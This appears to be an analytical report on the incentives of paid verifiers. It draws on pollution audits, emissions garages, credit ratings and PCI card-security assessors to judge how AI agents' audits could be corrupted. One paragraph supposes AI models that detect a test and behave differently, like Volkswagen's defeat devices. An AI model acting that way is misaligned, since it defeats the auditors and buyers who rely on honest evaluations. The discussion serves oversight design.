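In Strausz's main model, each producer appears once and leaves, so no client is especially important to the verifier. But few companies train frontier models, and each would return every year and pay a great deal. Suppose four clients each supply a quarter of the verifier's future profits. A client that fails its audit can take its business elsewhere, so a lenient pass saves the verifier $12.5 million, and p must reach 25% to keep it honest. The back-checks that were sufficient in the earlier example fall far short of this. At the same detection rate, they would have to cover half of all audits.

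Higher fees would not solve this, because doubling every fee doubles both what the verifier would lose on exposure and what each client can threaten to take away. If a verifier has n equal clients, losing one costs it V/n, and the condition becomes p ≥ 1/n whatever the size of V. The required chance of exposure is 4% with 25 clients and 50% with two.

The calculation assumes that a client who fails will certainly leave. If the chance of leaving is one in two, g falls to $6.25 million and the required p falls to 12.5%. A client cannot threaten to leave if it has no other verifier to go to or no right to choose one.

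Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) also conclude, in *The Credit Ratings Game*, that a rating agency is more prone to inflate the ratings of an issuer that brings it large or repeated business. They cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission finding that 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the deals in a sample of subprime mortgage securities. A verifier of frontier developers would probably have fewer than 12 clients.

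### Shopping for a verdict

Verifier shopping means choosing the verifier most likely to give a favourable result. It does not necessarily mislead anyone. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes a sponsor who picks a certifier for a product or idea. The certifier decides whether to endorse it and may demand changes, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the sponsor. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more users or lets the sponsor charge more.

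Sponsors with the most attractive offerings pick friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions, because users need little persuading. Weaker sponsors have to accept tougher certifiers to be believed. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found this pattern among real standards bodies, where better standards tended to go with friendlier bodies. So choosing an easy auditor doesn't by itself prove that Larkfield's agent is bad. The argument depends on users knowing how tough each certifier is, and a retailer's procurement team may not know which AI auditors are strict.

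Clients can also hide rejections. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2008), in *Fear of Rejection?*, studied sellers who can approach a demanding certifier first and move to an easier one if it rejects them. Bolton and colleagues say this strategy is attractive when the market doesn't observe the rejection. A vendor certified by the second auditor it tried then looks the same as one that went to that auditor first.

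Bolton and colleagues model these problems in credit rating. An agency sets a fee and assesses an investment, and the issuer pays only if it wants the rating published. Nobody buys a bad rating, so the agency gets its fee only when it gives a good one. Some investors understand this, but others, such as pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on returns, take ratings at face value. The agency inflates its rating when the fee exceeds its expected loss of reputation, so the earlier condition for honesty, g ≤ pV, applies with the fee as g. Inflation is more likely in a boom because more investors trust ratings and fewer defaults expose bad ones.

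Shopping for auditors does harm even when every auditor is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all agents are unsafe and an honest auditor misjudges one agent in five. If a vendor hires a single auditor and passes, the agent has an 80% chance of being safe. If every vendor instead consults three auditors, whose errors are independent, and shows buyers only a pass, an unsafe agent gets at least one pass 49% of the time and a safe one 99% of the time. A certified agent then has only a 67% chance of being safe. An informed buyer would allow for this, but a buyer who takes the certificate at face value would still assume 80%.

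No auditor in this example did anything wrong, so the reputation condition does not capture the problem. It gets worse when audits are less accurate, which matters for AI agents because methods for testing them are unsettled. AIUC-1 avoids part of the problem because AIUC runs the attacks itself. Larkfield can shop only for the firm that reviews its documents, although it can still choose a different scheme.

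Bolton and colleagues find that paying rating agencies up front removes their incentive to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop among agencies for the best rating, so agencies would also have to disclose every rating an issuer requests. An agency that has already been paid might do careless work, so someone would have to check its methods.

### When does competition among verifiers help?

The models differ on competition because they deal with different failures. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier can withhold information but cannot lie, and competition can lead to full revelation. A vendor with an unusually good agent would pay a certifier to prove how good the agent is, so a rival certifier can win business by revealing more.

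Competition has drawbacks when verifiers can lie or clients can discard bad results. It divides future business among several firms, which lowers V for each, and it lets an unhappy client switch to another firm, which raises g. It also gives clients more opinions to choose from. Bolton and colleagues find that, when enough investors are trusting, two honest rating agencies can produce a worse outcome than one. Two honest agencies still produce a better outcome than one that inflates its ratings, and requiring issuers to buy ratings from both would remove the incentive to inflate and the opportunity to shop for a better rating.

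In Strausz's model, buyers abandon a certifier that lies, but buyers who need certificates may have no alternative if only one firm issues them. A monopolist caught lying would then lose much less business than its size suggests. A competing verifier makes both buyers' and clients' threats to leave more credible.

Competition raises quality when buyers can tell strict verifiers from lenient ones, care about the difference, and can see failed attempts at certification. *Competition in Certification Markets* (Fazeli, 2019) models rival certifiers that compete on strictness as well as fees. One sets a high standard and the other a minimal one, and buyers can infer something about a seller's quality from which one it chooses. An open standard can obscure that signal. If a strict auditor and a lenient one both lead to the same AIUC-1 certificate, buyers see one grade instead of two, and competition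 is then likely to favour the cheaper audit.

### What the condition leaves out

The condition shows when honesty is in an auditor's interest, but many auditors would refuse to sign a false report even when lying would benefit them. Strausz considers documented cases of capture rare. That may be because reputation and professional ethics usually prevent capture, or because few people look for it. Ethics probably protects better against outright lies than in judgement calls, such as when to stop attacking an agent, because an auditor can make these calls in a client's favour without feeling dishonest.

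Legal liability increases what a verifier loses if it is exposed. If a court would also make the verifier pay damages of L, the condition becomes g ≤ p(V + L). In the first example, with p at 0.5%, L would have to be $350 million to keep the verifier honest, and a small audit firm could not pay that without insurance. Lawsuits can also raise p, because they give injured parties a reason to investigate. Credit rating agencies largely escaped this pressure. Bolton and colleagues note that the agencies won most of the cases against them by arguing that ratings are free speech and carry extensive disclaimers.

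A non-profit verifier may care about the public as well as its income. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier of environmental quality that values both, and finds that its incentive to mislead grows with the weight it puts on revenue. But a non-profit that depends on developers' fees still has to keep its clients. Standards bodies face a similar difficulty. According to *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005), a body that is closer to users gives more believable endorsements but may drive away the technology's sponsors.

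Informed buyers can change every term. They raise p by reading reports and comparing them with what the product does, and they lower g by refusing to pay for certificates from verifiers they know are lenient. Few buyers of AI agents can do this today, and it may get harder. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes scarce human time. Buyers could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when the systems share blind spots. A back-check that misses the same errors as the original audit would add little to p.

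## What happens in practice when the audited firm pays?

It is hard to find out how often paid auditors mislead, because a false report looks like a true one until someone repeats the measurements. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that included such repeat measurements. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen and paid at about half of 473 industrial plants, then compared the auditors' reports and the plants' pollution with those at the other half.

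### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court has required heavily polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, samples the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams had to recertify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported.

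The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. In the treatment group, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and the researchers checked readings at some of these plants without telling the auditors or the regulator.

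Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the legal limit for boiler dust, and that 73% had readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The back-checks put only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants cleaned up only as much as they had to, the back-checks would have clustered there too. Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors reported. An auditor bribed to hide pollution has no reason to overstate it, so these readings suggest that auditors were inventing safe-looking numbers to save the cost of measuring. Across all pollutants, the audits overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points.

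Under the new arrangement, that overstatement fell by roughly 80%, to about 5 points. False reporting continued, though, with 39% of the treatment group's dust reports still in the narrow band, against 14% of the back-checks. Some audit firms worked for both groups at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at treatment plants than at ordinary ones. The same firm's honesty varied with who had hired it and whether anyone would check, so the reform didn't depend on replacing bad auditors with good ones.

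Treatment plants also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because honest reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to expect a penalty. The regulator's records show that it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. The size of the average effect depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the plants had records of violations.

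### Which part of the package worked?

The sample was too small to test each change separately, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment, pooled payment or back-checks would have worked alone. The bonus for accuracy started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its effect. When it started, reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations in the treatment group and stayed flat in the control group. This comparison wasn't randomised, and something else might have changed at the same time. The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Audit firms reported more accurately at ordinary plants when one of their clients had recently been back-checked, apparently because they realised those plants might be checked too.

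Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. A firm that worked in both groups had the extra money in both, yet its reports improved mainly in one. Auditors who began doing the job properly also didn't, on average, make more money from each audit. They received about 21,000 rupees more per plant than the ordinary price, but an auditor who had previously skipped the measurements would have spent about 26,000 more on travel, sampling and laboratory tests.

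Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the results, and it could keep choosing lenient auditors if back-checks were the only change. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still cut corners. In terms of the previous section's condition for honesty, assignment and pooled payment reduce the gain from leniency, while back-checks raise the chance of exposure. The reasoning is good, but the experiment tested only the whole package, so it doesn't show how well any part would work alone. It also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

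A tentative estimate puts the cost at about $1,300 per plant, including cleanup, and the benefits from lower pollution at $7,300. Both figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

Gujarat's reform took away the client's choice of auditor. Vehicle inspections in New York State show what happens as clients get more choice. Private garages there test cars' emissions at a price set by the state, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Since garages can't lower the price, they can attract customers by passing their cars instead. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test fee.

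*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Each additional facility within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controlling for the car's make, model, age and mileage, and for neighbourhood and year. About 7,000 in every 100,000 cars failed, and one more nearby rival would turn about 90 of those failures into passes. The average effect is small, but the first rival seems to matter about three times as much.

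Two comparisons make competition a convincing explanation, although the study was not an experiment. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby testing facilities. The effect also appeared almost entirely in cars whose tests were easier to cheat. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but the computer then shows some self-checks as incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks in cars from 2000 or earlier and only one in newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate for the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones, so the stricter limit removed nearly all the harm from competition.

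New garages responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established garages did. This is a bad sign for AI assurance, where almost every verifier is new and needs its first clients.

Competition explains only a small part of the cheating in emissions testing. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed the older tailpipe test. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately after the change. A verifier with no nearby rival may still be lenient because it wants the customer's other business or gains nothing by being strict.

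### Two website seals with similar fees

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to display to reassure visitors. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared sites that held the seal with about half a million other popular sites, using ratings from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor gave each site a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4% of sites with the seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Sites with the seal were still less trustworthy when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or collected email addresses, which have more ways to fail the tests. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011), reports the same main result.

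A real weakness of the comparison is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, while TRUSTe mostly certified privacy policies, so a site could follow TRUSTe's rules and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as the paper discloses. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. This is evidence of some initial checking, but TRUSTe had also received 3,416 complaints about its members since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had deceived consumers through its seal programme.

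A competing privacy seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of its 287 sites (about 1%) were untrustworthy, although with so few sites the difference from uncertified ones could be due to chance. Both programs charged the sites they certified, up to $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnLine, so client payment can't explain the difference between them. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau with a satisfactory record on complaints, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves. But the stricter program was less successful commercially. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it later closed to new applicants.

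Untrustworthy sites had more reason to want a seal that was easy to get. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 was untrustworthy, but by January 2006, 3.4% of its 1,554 certified sites were. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. It still suggests that the respectable companies that join a scheme first are a poor guide to later members, which benefit from the reputation the first ones built.

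### Credit ratings and the mortgage failure

Rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s, when they switched to charging the companies that issue bonds. Around that time, cheap photocopying made it hard to stop investors from sharing ratings. Anyone who tried to sell AI audit reports to buyers would face the same problem.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until Fitch grew into a serious rival. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used those differences to study company ratings from 1995 to 2006. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings were less closely related to bond yields and predicted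 defaults less well. In one calculation, companies with low ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with high ratings when Fitch's share was small, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

Becker and Milbourn's explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that made a good reputation worth protecting. Shopping for ratings probably wasn't the cause, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate almost every American corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. The causal claim is less certain than the one from Gujarat, because Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out in several ways, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) returned to the same problem.

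Reputation and competition have worked better elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2003 study by Covitz and Harrison, which found strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and Standard & Poor's between 1997 and 2002. They also cite research that found insurance companies' ratings became more informative when Standard & Poor's began to compete with A.M. Best, the established agency. Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, but investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly, and the forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may be rated ten or twenty years before it matures. The results for government bonds are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that the two older agencies' ratings rose after Fitch gained market share but fell after DBRS, a smaller rival, gained share, and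 that pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

The largest failure came in mortgage securities, which Becker and Milbourn did not study. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on the repayments in layers, with the lower layers absorbing the first losses. The agencies gave many top layers their best rating, AAA, and many of these securities collapsed in value when American house prices fell. The banks that arranged the deals paid for the ratings and could avoid an unwelcome one by withholding information about the loans, which a company with public accounts can't easily do.

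Some evidence suggests that rating agencies' commercial interests affect their ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of other debts. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. Another study they cite compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

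But an agency with no conflict of interest could also have got these securities badly wrong. Suppose a pool has 1,000 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top layer loses money only after 200 defaults. If the defaults are independent, about 50 loans will default and the top layer is almost perfectly safe. But suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing crash in which 32% of the loans default, and that otherwise only 2% do. The average is still 5%, but the top layer now has a 10% chance of losing money. An honest analyst who trusted a model that assumed independence would still give it the best rating.

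Complexity also makes the conflict of interest worse. In a theoretical model that Becker and Milbourn discuss, Skreta and Veldkamp show that issuers shop for ratings more as securities become more complex, which biases published ratings upwards. An agency whose clients like its results has little reason to look for faults in its model, so it is hard to tell how much of the bias comes from poor models and how much from payment by the issuer. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment, which reduced the reward for a good rating but did not correct poor models.

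Investors who relied on ratings did not always want accurate ones either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a warning that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors dislike downgrades of bonds they already own. A retailer that has built its customer service around Larkfield's agent may likewise not want the certificate withdrawn.

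### What carries over to AI?

In Gujarat, the same auditors behaved differently under different terms, and this is the lesson that applies most directly to AI. An audit firm's reputation, or its accreditation for other work, is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave when an AI company chooses and pays it. Price is more useful evidence, because a fee too low to cover the testing described in the report suggests that some of it was not done. The evidence from Gujarat also supports some reformers' proposal to pay AI auditors from a pooled fund, provided that someone also assigns the auditors and checks their work.

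That checking was cheap in Gujarat because the back-checkers could put the same instrument in the same chimney ten days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. Parts of an AI audit can be rechecked in a similar way. If the tester kept a copy of Larkfield's agent and all 1,000 attacks, a second tester could run them again. An agent that gives way to 2.5% of them should fail about 25 times, though the number would usually vary by chance between 15 and 35. A result of 100 would need an explanation. A back-checker could also confirm that the approval logs are real and that the £200 limit was switched on.

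It is much harder to check whether the first tester should have found an attack that the second one invented. There is no agreed way to measure this, and the difference may reflect skill, luck or changes to the agent since the first test. Repeating a test also doesn't help if the product can detect it. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes how Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests because the company had installed devices that detected when a test was under way and changed how the car ran. The cars would have passed at a second laboratory too. AI models that can detect a test pose the same problem.

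For frontier developers, mortgage ratings are probably a closer comparison than Gujarat's chimney audits. In both mortgage ratings and AI assurance, the product is complex, there are few clients, the verifier depends on the client for information, and the worst errors may not show for years. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to cut off a plant's electricity, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they knew this. An honest report on an AI company will have less effect if none of its readers can impose a comparable penalty.

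## What did payment-card security learn from its assessors?

A shop that breaks Visa's and MasterCard's security rules may owe millions of dollars after a theft, and a payment processor can't handle card payments without their approval. Visa and MasterCard have also relied on paid private assessors for more than twenty years, so their experience shows how far strong enforcement can make up for letting companies choose and pay their own verifiers.

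### Who checks the shops, and who pays for a theft?

Five card brands (American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa) founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The council publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), whose twelve main requirements cover firewalls, encryption, access, logging, testing and other protections for card data. It also qualifies the private firms, known as Qualified Security Assessors (QSAs), that check companies against the standard.

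A retailer hires and pays its own Qualified Security Assessor (QSA). According to the US Federal Trade Commission (2016), the card companies require a QSA audit of businesses that process more than a million card transactions a year. The assessor interviews staff, reads policies, examines systems and writes a Report on Compliance for the retailer to show its bank or the card companies. An approved firm must also scan the retailer's systems for weaknesses at least once a quarter.

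Enforcement runs through contracts, and the council itself issues no fines. The retailer's bank, called the acquiring bank, promises the card brands that it will cover certain losses. After a theft, the brands add up the cost of fraud and replacement cards and bill the acquiring bank, which passes the bill to a processor or the retailer if its contracts allow. Manatt's *Cincinnati Court Rules Against Merchant Services Company Over Data Breach Fines* describes a case in which malware at Spec's, a chain of liquor stores, exposed more than 550,000 cards. Visa and MasterCard billed a unit of Citigroup, which billed the processor First Data. First Data then lost in court against Spec's.

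Other retailers have signed harsher contracts. Orrick (2021) reports that a court made a hospitality company pay its bank, despite the company's argument that no evidence showed attackers had used its customers' card data. A retailer may also be unable to challenge the card brand directly. Ropes & Gray's *New York Supreme Court Rules That Merchant Lacks Standing to Sue MasterCard* (2016) describes a ruling that Jetro, a merchant that had a contract with its bank but not with MasterCard, could not sue MasterCard over the charges.

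A retailer that hires a lenient QSA therefore risks its own money as well as other people's, whereas a bank that bought a generous rating for a mortgage security could sell the security and leave investors with the loss. On this reasoning, card assessors ought to be more honest than credit rating agencies were.

### CardSystems and the bank that waited for the report

CardSystems Solutions wanted to process card payments for Merrick Bank, which served about 125,000 merchants. Merrick refused until an assessor had certified CardSystems under Visa's own security programme, a forerunner of PCI DSS. CardSystems hired Savvis, which told Visa in June 2004 that the processor was in "Full Compliance". Merrick then let CardSystems start work. In May 2005 CardSystems reported a break-in. Investigators estimated that the hackers might have taken up to 40 million card numbers.

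In *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2010), Merrick alleged that CardSystems had stored unencrypted card data for more than five years by the time Savvis approved it. If so, the certificate was wrong from the start. Merrick also claimed that Cable & Wireless, which carried out the earlier part of the assessment, spent one to three days in Arizona, where CardSystems was based, and that Savvis sent nobody there in 2004.

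Visa's rules made the banks that sponsored CardSystems pay whether or not they were at fault. The U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona's *Cumis Insurance Society Inc v. Merrick Bank Corporation et al* (2010), an order in a related case, describes how Visa offered the card-issuing banks a quick settlement, always for less than their reported losses. The sponsoring banks funded the settlement, and Merrick said its share was about 70%. Merrick sued Savvis over payments that InfoLawGroup's *Merrick Bank v. Savvis* (2009) puts at $16 million.

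Savvis answered that it had written the report for CardSystems to give to Visa. Every page was marked "CONFIDENTIAL" and "Not for redistribution". The court had already dismissed a claim against Savvis from Cumis, an insurer of credit unions that had issued some of the stolen cards, because those credit unions were no different from everyone else in the card system. Merrick, however, said it was one of seven banks seeking to work with CardSystems, and it had made certification a condition. In January 2010 the judge let Merrick's case continue, without deciding whether Savvis had been careless. It is unclear how the suit ended.

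The distinction would also matter to Larkfield's customers. A retailer resembles Merrick if it tells Larkfield it won't sign until it sees the audit and makes sure the auditor knows this, while one that finds the certificate on Larkfield's website is closer to Cumis's credit unions.

### Heartland passed while malware was on its network

Heartland Payment Systems, another processor, lost more than 88 million card numbers to hackers in 2008. The Delaware Superior Court (2024) describes in detail the assessment that came just before the breach.

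Heartland was supposed to keep its office network separate from the one that handled cards. In December 2007 a hacker used SQL injection, which involves typing commands into a form that expects ordinary text, to get malware onto the office network through a payroll program. Heartland noticed within two days but missed some of the malware. Its assessor, Trustwave, began the annual review the next month. According to an internal Trustwave email, Heartland described the incident as a weakness it had found, without mentioning that someone had used it. Trustwave interviewed 18 employees, reviewed 17 documents and issued its final report in April 2008. The earliest known intrusion into the card network came on 14 May.

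Trustwave's scans in August and September 2007 had left out the payroll program because it was on the office network. The PCI scanning rules made Heartland responsible for setting the scope, much as AIUC-1 lets a vendor decide which agent to submit. But three entries in an appendix to Trustwave's report mentioned remote access to the card network. An expert for Heartland's insurers argued that this connection should have brought the infected office network into the assessment. The insurers also complained that Trustwave had assigned an inexperienced assessor.

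Those insurers, Lexington and Beazley, had paid Heartland $30 million and wanted it back from Trustwave, whose fees they estimated at about $80,000. (Beazley now insures AI agents through AIUC.) A 2007 contract limited Trustwave's liability to the fees it had received, but in another clause Trustwave promised to cover certain claims against Heartland. The court could not tell from the text which clause prevailed. It held that the limit was enforceable if it applied, because security firms would otherwise have to raise their prices dramatically or risk bankruptcy after a single mistake.

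A contractual cap on liability greatly reduces an assessor's financial incentive to be careful. If a careless assessor has a 5% chance of being exposed, a liability of $30 million means an expected loss of $1.5 million. If the contract caps liability at $80,000, the expected loss falls to $4,000, plus any damage to the assessor's reputation.

In 2019 the court dismissed most of the insurers' claims because they came too late, leaving only those based on Trustwave's promises to indemnify Heartland. In March 2024, nearly sixteen years after the report, it ruled that these needed a trial. The final outcome is unclear. By the time of that ruling, Trustwave had discarded the report's working papers, which it would ordinarily have had to keep for only three years. The judge saw no sign of bad faith, but their loss left less evidence of how well Trustwave had done its job.

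### The suits over Target and Euronet

Trustwave also assessed the retailer Target and told the company it was compliant two months before thieves stole 40 million card numbers in 2013, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. Two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued both companies in March 2014 and alleged that Trustwave had also monitored Target's network. Trustwave's chief executive denied this in SC Magazine's *Trustwave responds to Target breach lawsuit, bank drops out*. Both banks dropped the suit after about a week without saying why, so it produced no finding on whether the assessment was any good. They asked for a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let them sue again, according to Digital Transactions' *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit*.

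An insurer in the AIG group sued Trustwave over a data breach at Euronet, a card processor. A Delaware judge dismissed some claims and let others proceed, according to Salvatore (2016), in *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach*. The dismissed claims rested on an implied warranty, a promise that the law reads into a contract even if it isn't written there. According to JD Supra's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA. v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc*, Delaware law recognises no implied warranty that an inspector's report is accurate. A client can still sue for breach of contract, but the contract often limits the damages.

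No known ruling in these four disputes made an assessor pay. That is weak evidence about the quality of the assessments, because the outcomes depended largely on who could sue, how late they could sue and under which contract.

### How long does a pass last?

Visa warned on every page of its public list of compliant companies that an assessment was only a "snapshot". Verizon, a telecoms company and large QSA, has measured how quickly assessments go out of date. Its assessors visit some clients several months before the annual review and record which controls are in place.

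Few companies used to pass these interim checks. According to Digital Transactions, 7.5% passed in Verizon's 2013 report, 11.1% in the 2014 report and 20% in the 2015 report. The share of organisations in full compliance then rose to 48.4% in 2015 and 55.4% in 2016, before slipping to 52.5% in 2017 (Digital Transactions, *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years*). It was 27.9% in Verizon's 2020 report (Security Magazine, *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure*).

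Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives the newest figures, which are for 2023. Organisations did best at encrypting card data in transit, where 90.5% met every control, and worst at regularly testing their systems, where only 47.6% did. No more than 47.6% can therefore have met all twelve requirements, and the true share was probably much lower. If failures on different requirements were independent, only about 1% would have met all twelve. But a badly run company is likely to fail several at once, so the true share lies somewhere between 1% and 47.6%.

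"Full compliance" is a harsh measure, though, because a company fails it by missing a single control. On average, companies lacked 9.1% of the controls for testing and between 2.3% and 5.8% of the controls for each of the other requirements. One of the larger and most basic gaps was that more than a quarter of organisations had no proper inventory of the systems the standard applied to, the kind of mistake that started Heartland's trouble.

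These numbers also come from a small sample of one firm's clients. All twelve of the 2023 percentages are exact multiples of 1/63, which suggests that Verizon counted 63 organisations. The 2022 percentages fit a sample of 34. A ten-point change from one year to the next could easily be chance. Verizon also sells advice on staying compliant, so it benefits when companies worry about lapses. Even so, its reports have found widespread lapses for more than a decade.

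### Was any breached company compliant?

Officials at the council and at Visa have repeatedly said that no company has been found compliant at the time of its breach. This would be strong evidence that compliance protects companies if the comparison were fair. If compliance gave no protection and 27.9% of companies were fully compliant at any moment, the chance that ten breached companies would all be non-compliant would be only about 4%, and a longer unbroken run would be even less likely.

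The comparison is unfair because investigators look much harder at a company after a breach. Heartland offered Visa its 2008 report as proof of compliance. Visa rejected it, partly because the forensic investigation had been more thorough. Andrew Valentine, who worked on that investigation and later became the insurers' expert, testified that the investigators used different tools from assessors and were answering a different question. If similar teams spent weeks inside companies that had not suffered a breach, they would probably find many more of those companies non-compliant too.

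The claim is also partly circular. Visa decided that the payroll program's vulnerability to SQL injection violated PCI DSS. Since the standard requires companies to fix such vulnerabilities, almost any break-in through one can count as proof that the company was not compliant. The claim would be testable only if the council said in advance what kind of breach could happen to a compliant company.

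The people making these judgements also had their own interests. Visa helped found the council that owns the standard and decided how much Heartland owed for violating it. Visa relied on a report from Verizon, which competes with Trustwave for assessments. These interests don't mean the finding was wrong, and the connections between Heartland's two networks were real. But nobody in the process had an incentive to conclude that Heartland had followed the standard and the standard had failed.

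A better test would send the same investigators to breached companies and to similar companies without a breach, ideally without telling them which was which. Verizon's data offer a rough substitute. Only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed card breach met the logging requirement when they were breached, eWeek reported, citing Verizon's 2018 report. At interim checks in 2023, 60.3% of organisations met it. The years and methods differ, and companies that neglect their logs probably neglect other things, but the gap is large enough to suggest that companies that follow the standard are safer.

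Even if the council is right, that does little to reassure a bank that relies on assessments. CardSystems, Heartland and Target had all passed theirs. If none of them was compliant when it was breached, each report was either wrong when the assessor signed it or out of date within months, and a bank reading it could not have known.

### Assessors with other things to sell

Under a separate 2005 agreement, Heartland referred its own customers to Trustwave in return for a commission. An assessor with such an agreement risks losing referrals as well as audit fees if it displeases the client.

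Verizon sells a wider range of services. *Beyond PCI*, a slide presentation by one of its directors, lists 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012, 12,000 forensic breach investigations in 2025 and 500,000 monitored devices. A firm that investigates thefts knows how thieves get in and can look for the same weaknesses in an assessment. But its QSAs may also assess controls that their colleagues sold or operate. The council's rules permit this but require assessors to disclose in their report that the client uses their firm's products.

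The council also reviews QSAs' reports through a quality programme, and can put a weak firm into remediation or remove it from the council's list. These reviews can catch missing evidence or careless reasoning, but they are weaker than Gujarat's back-checks because a convincing report can describe a network that the assessor barely examined.

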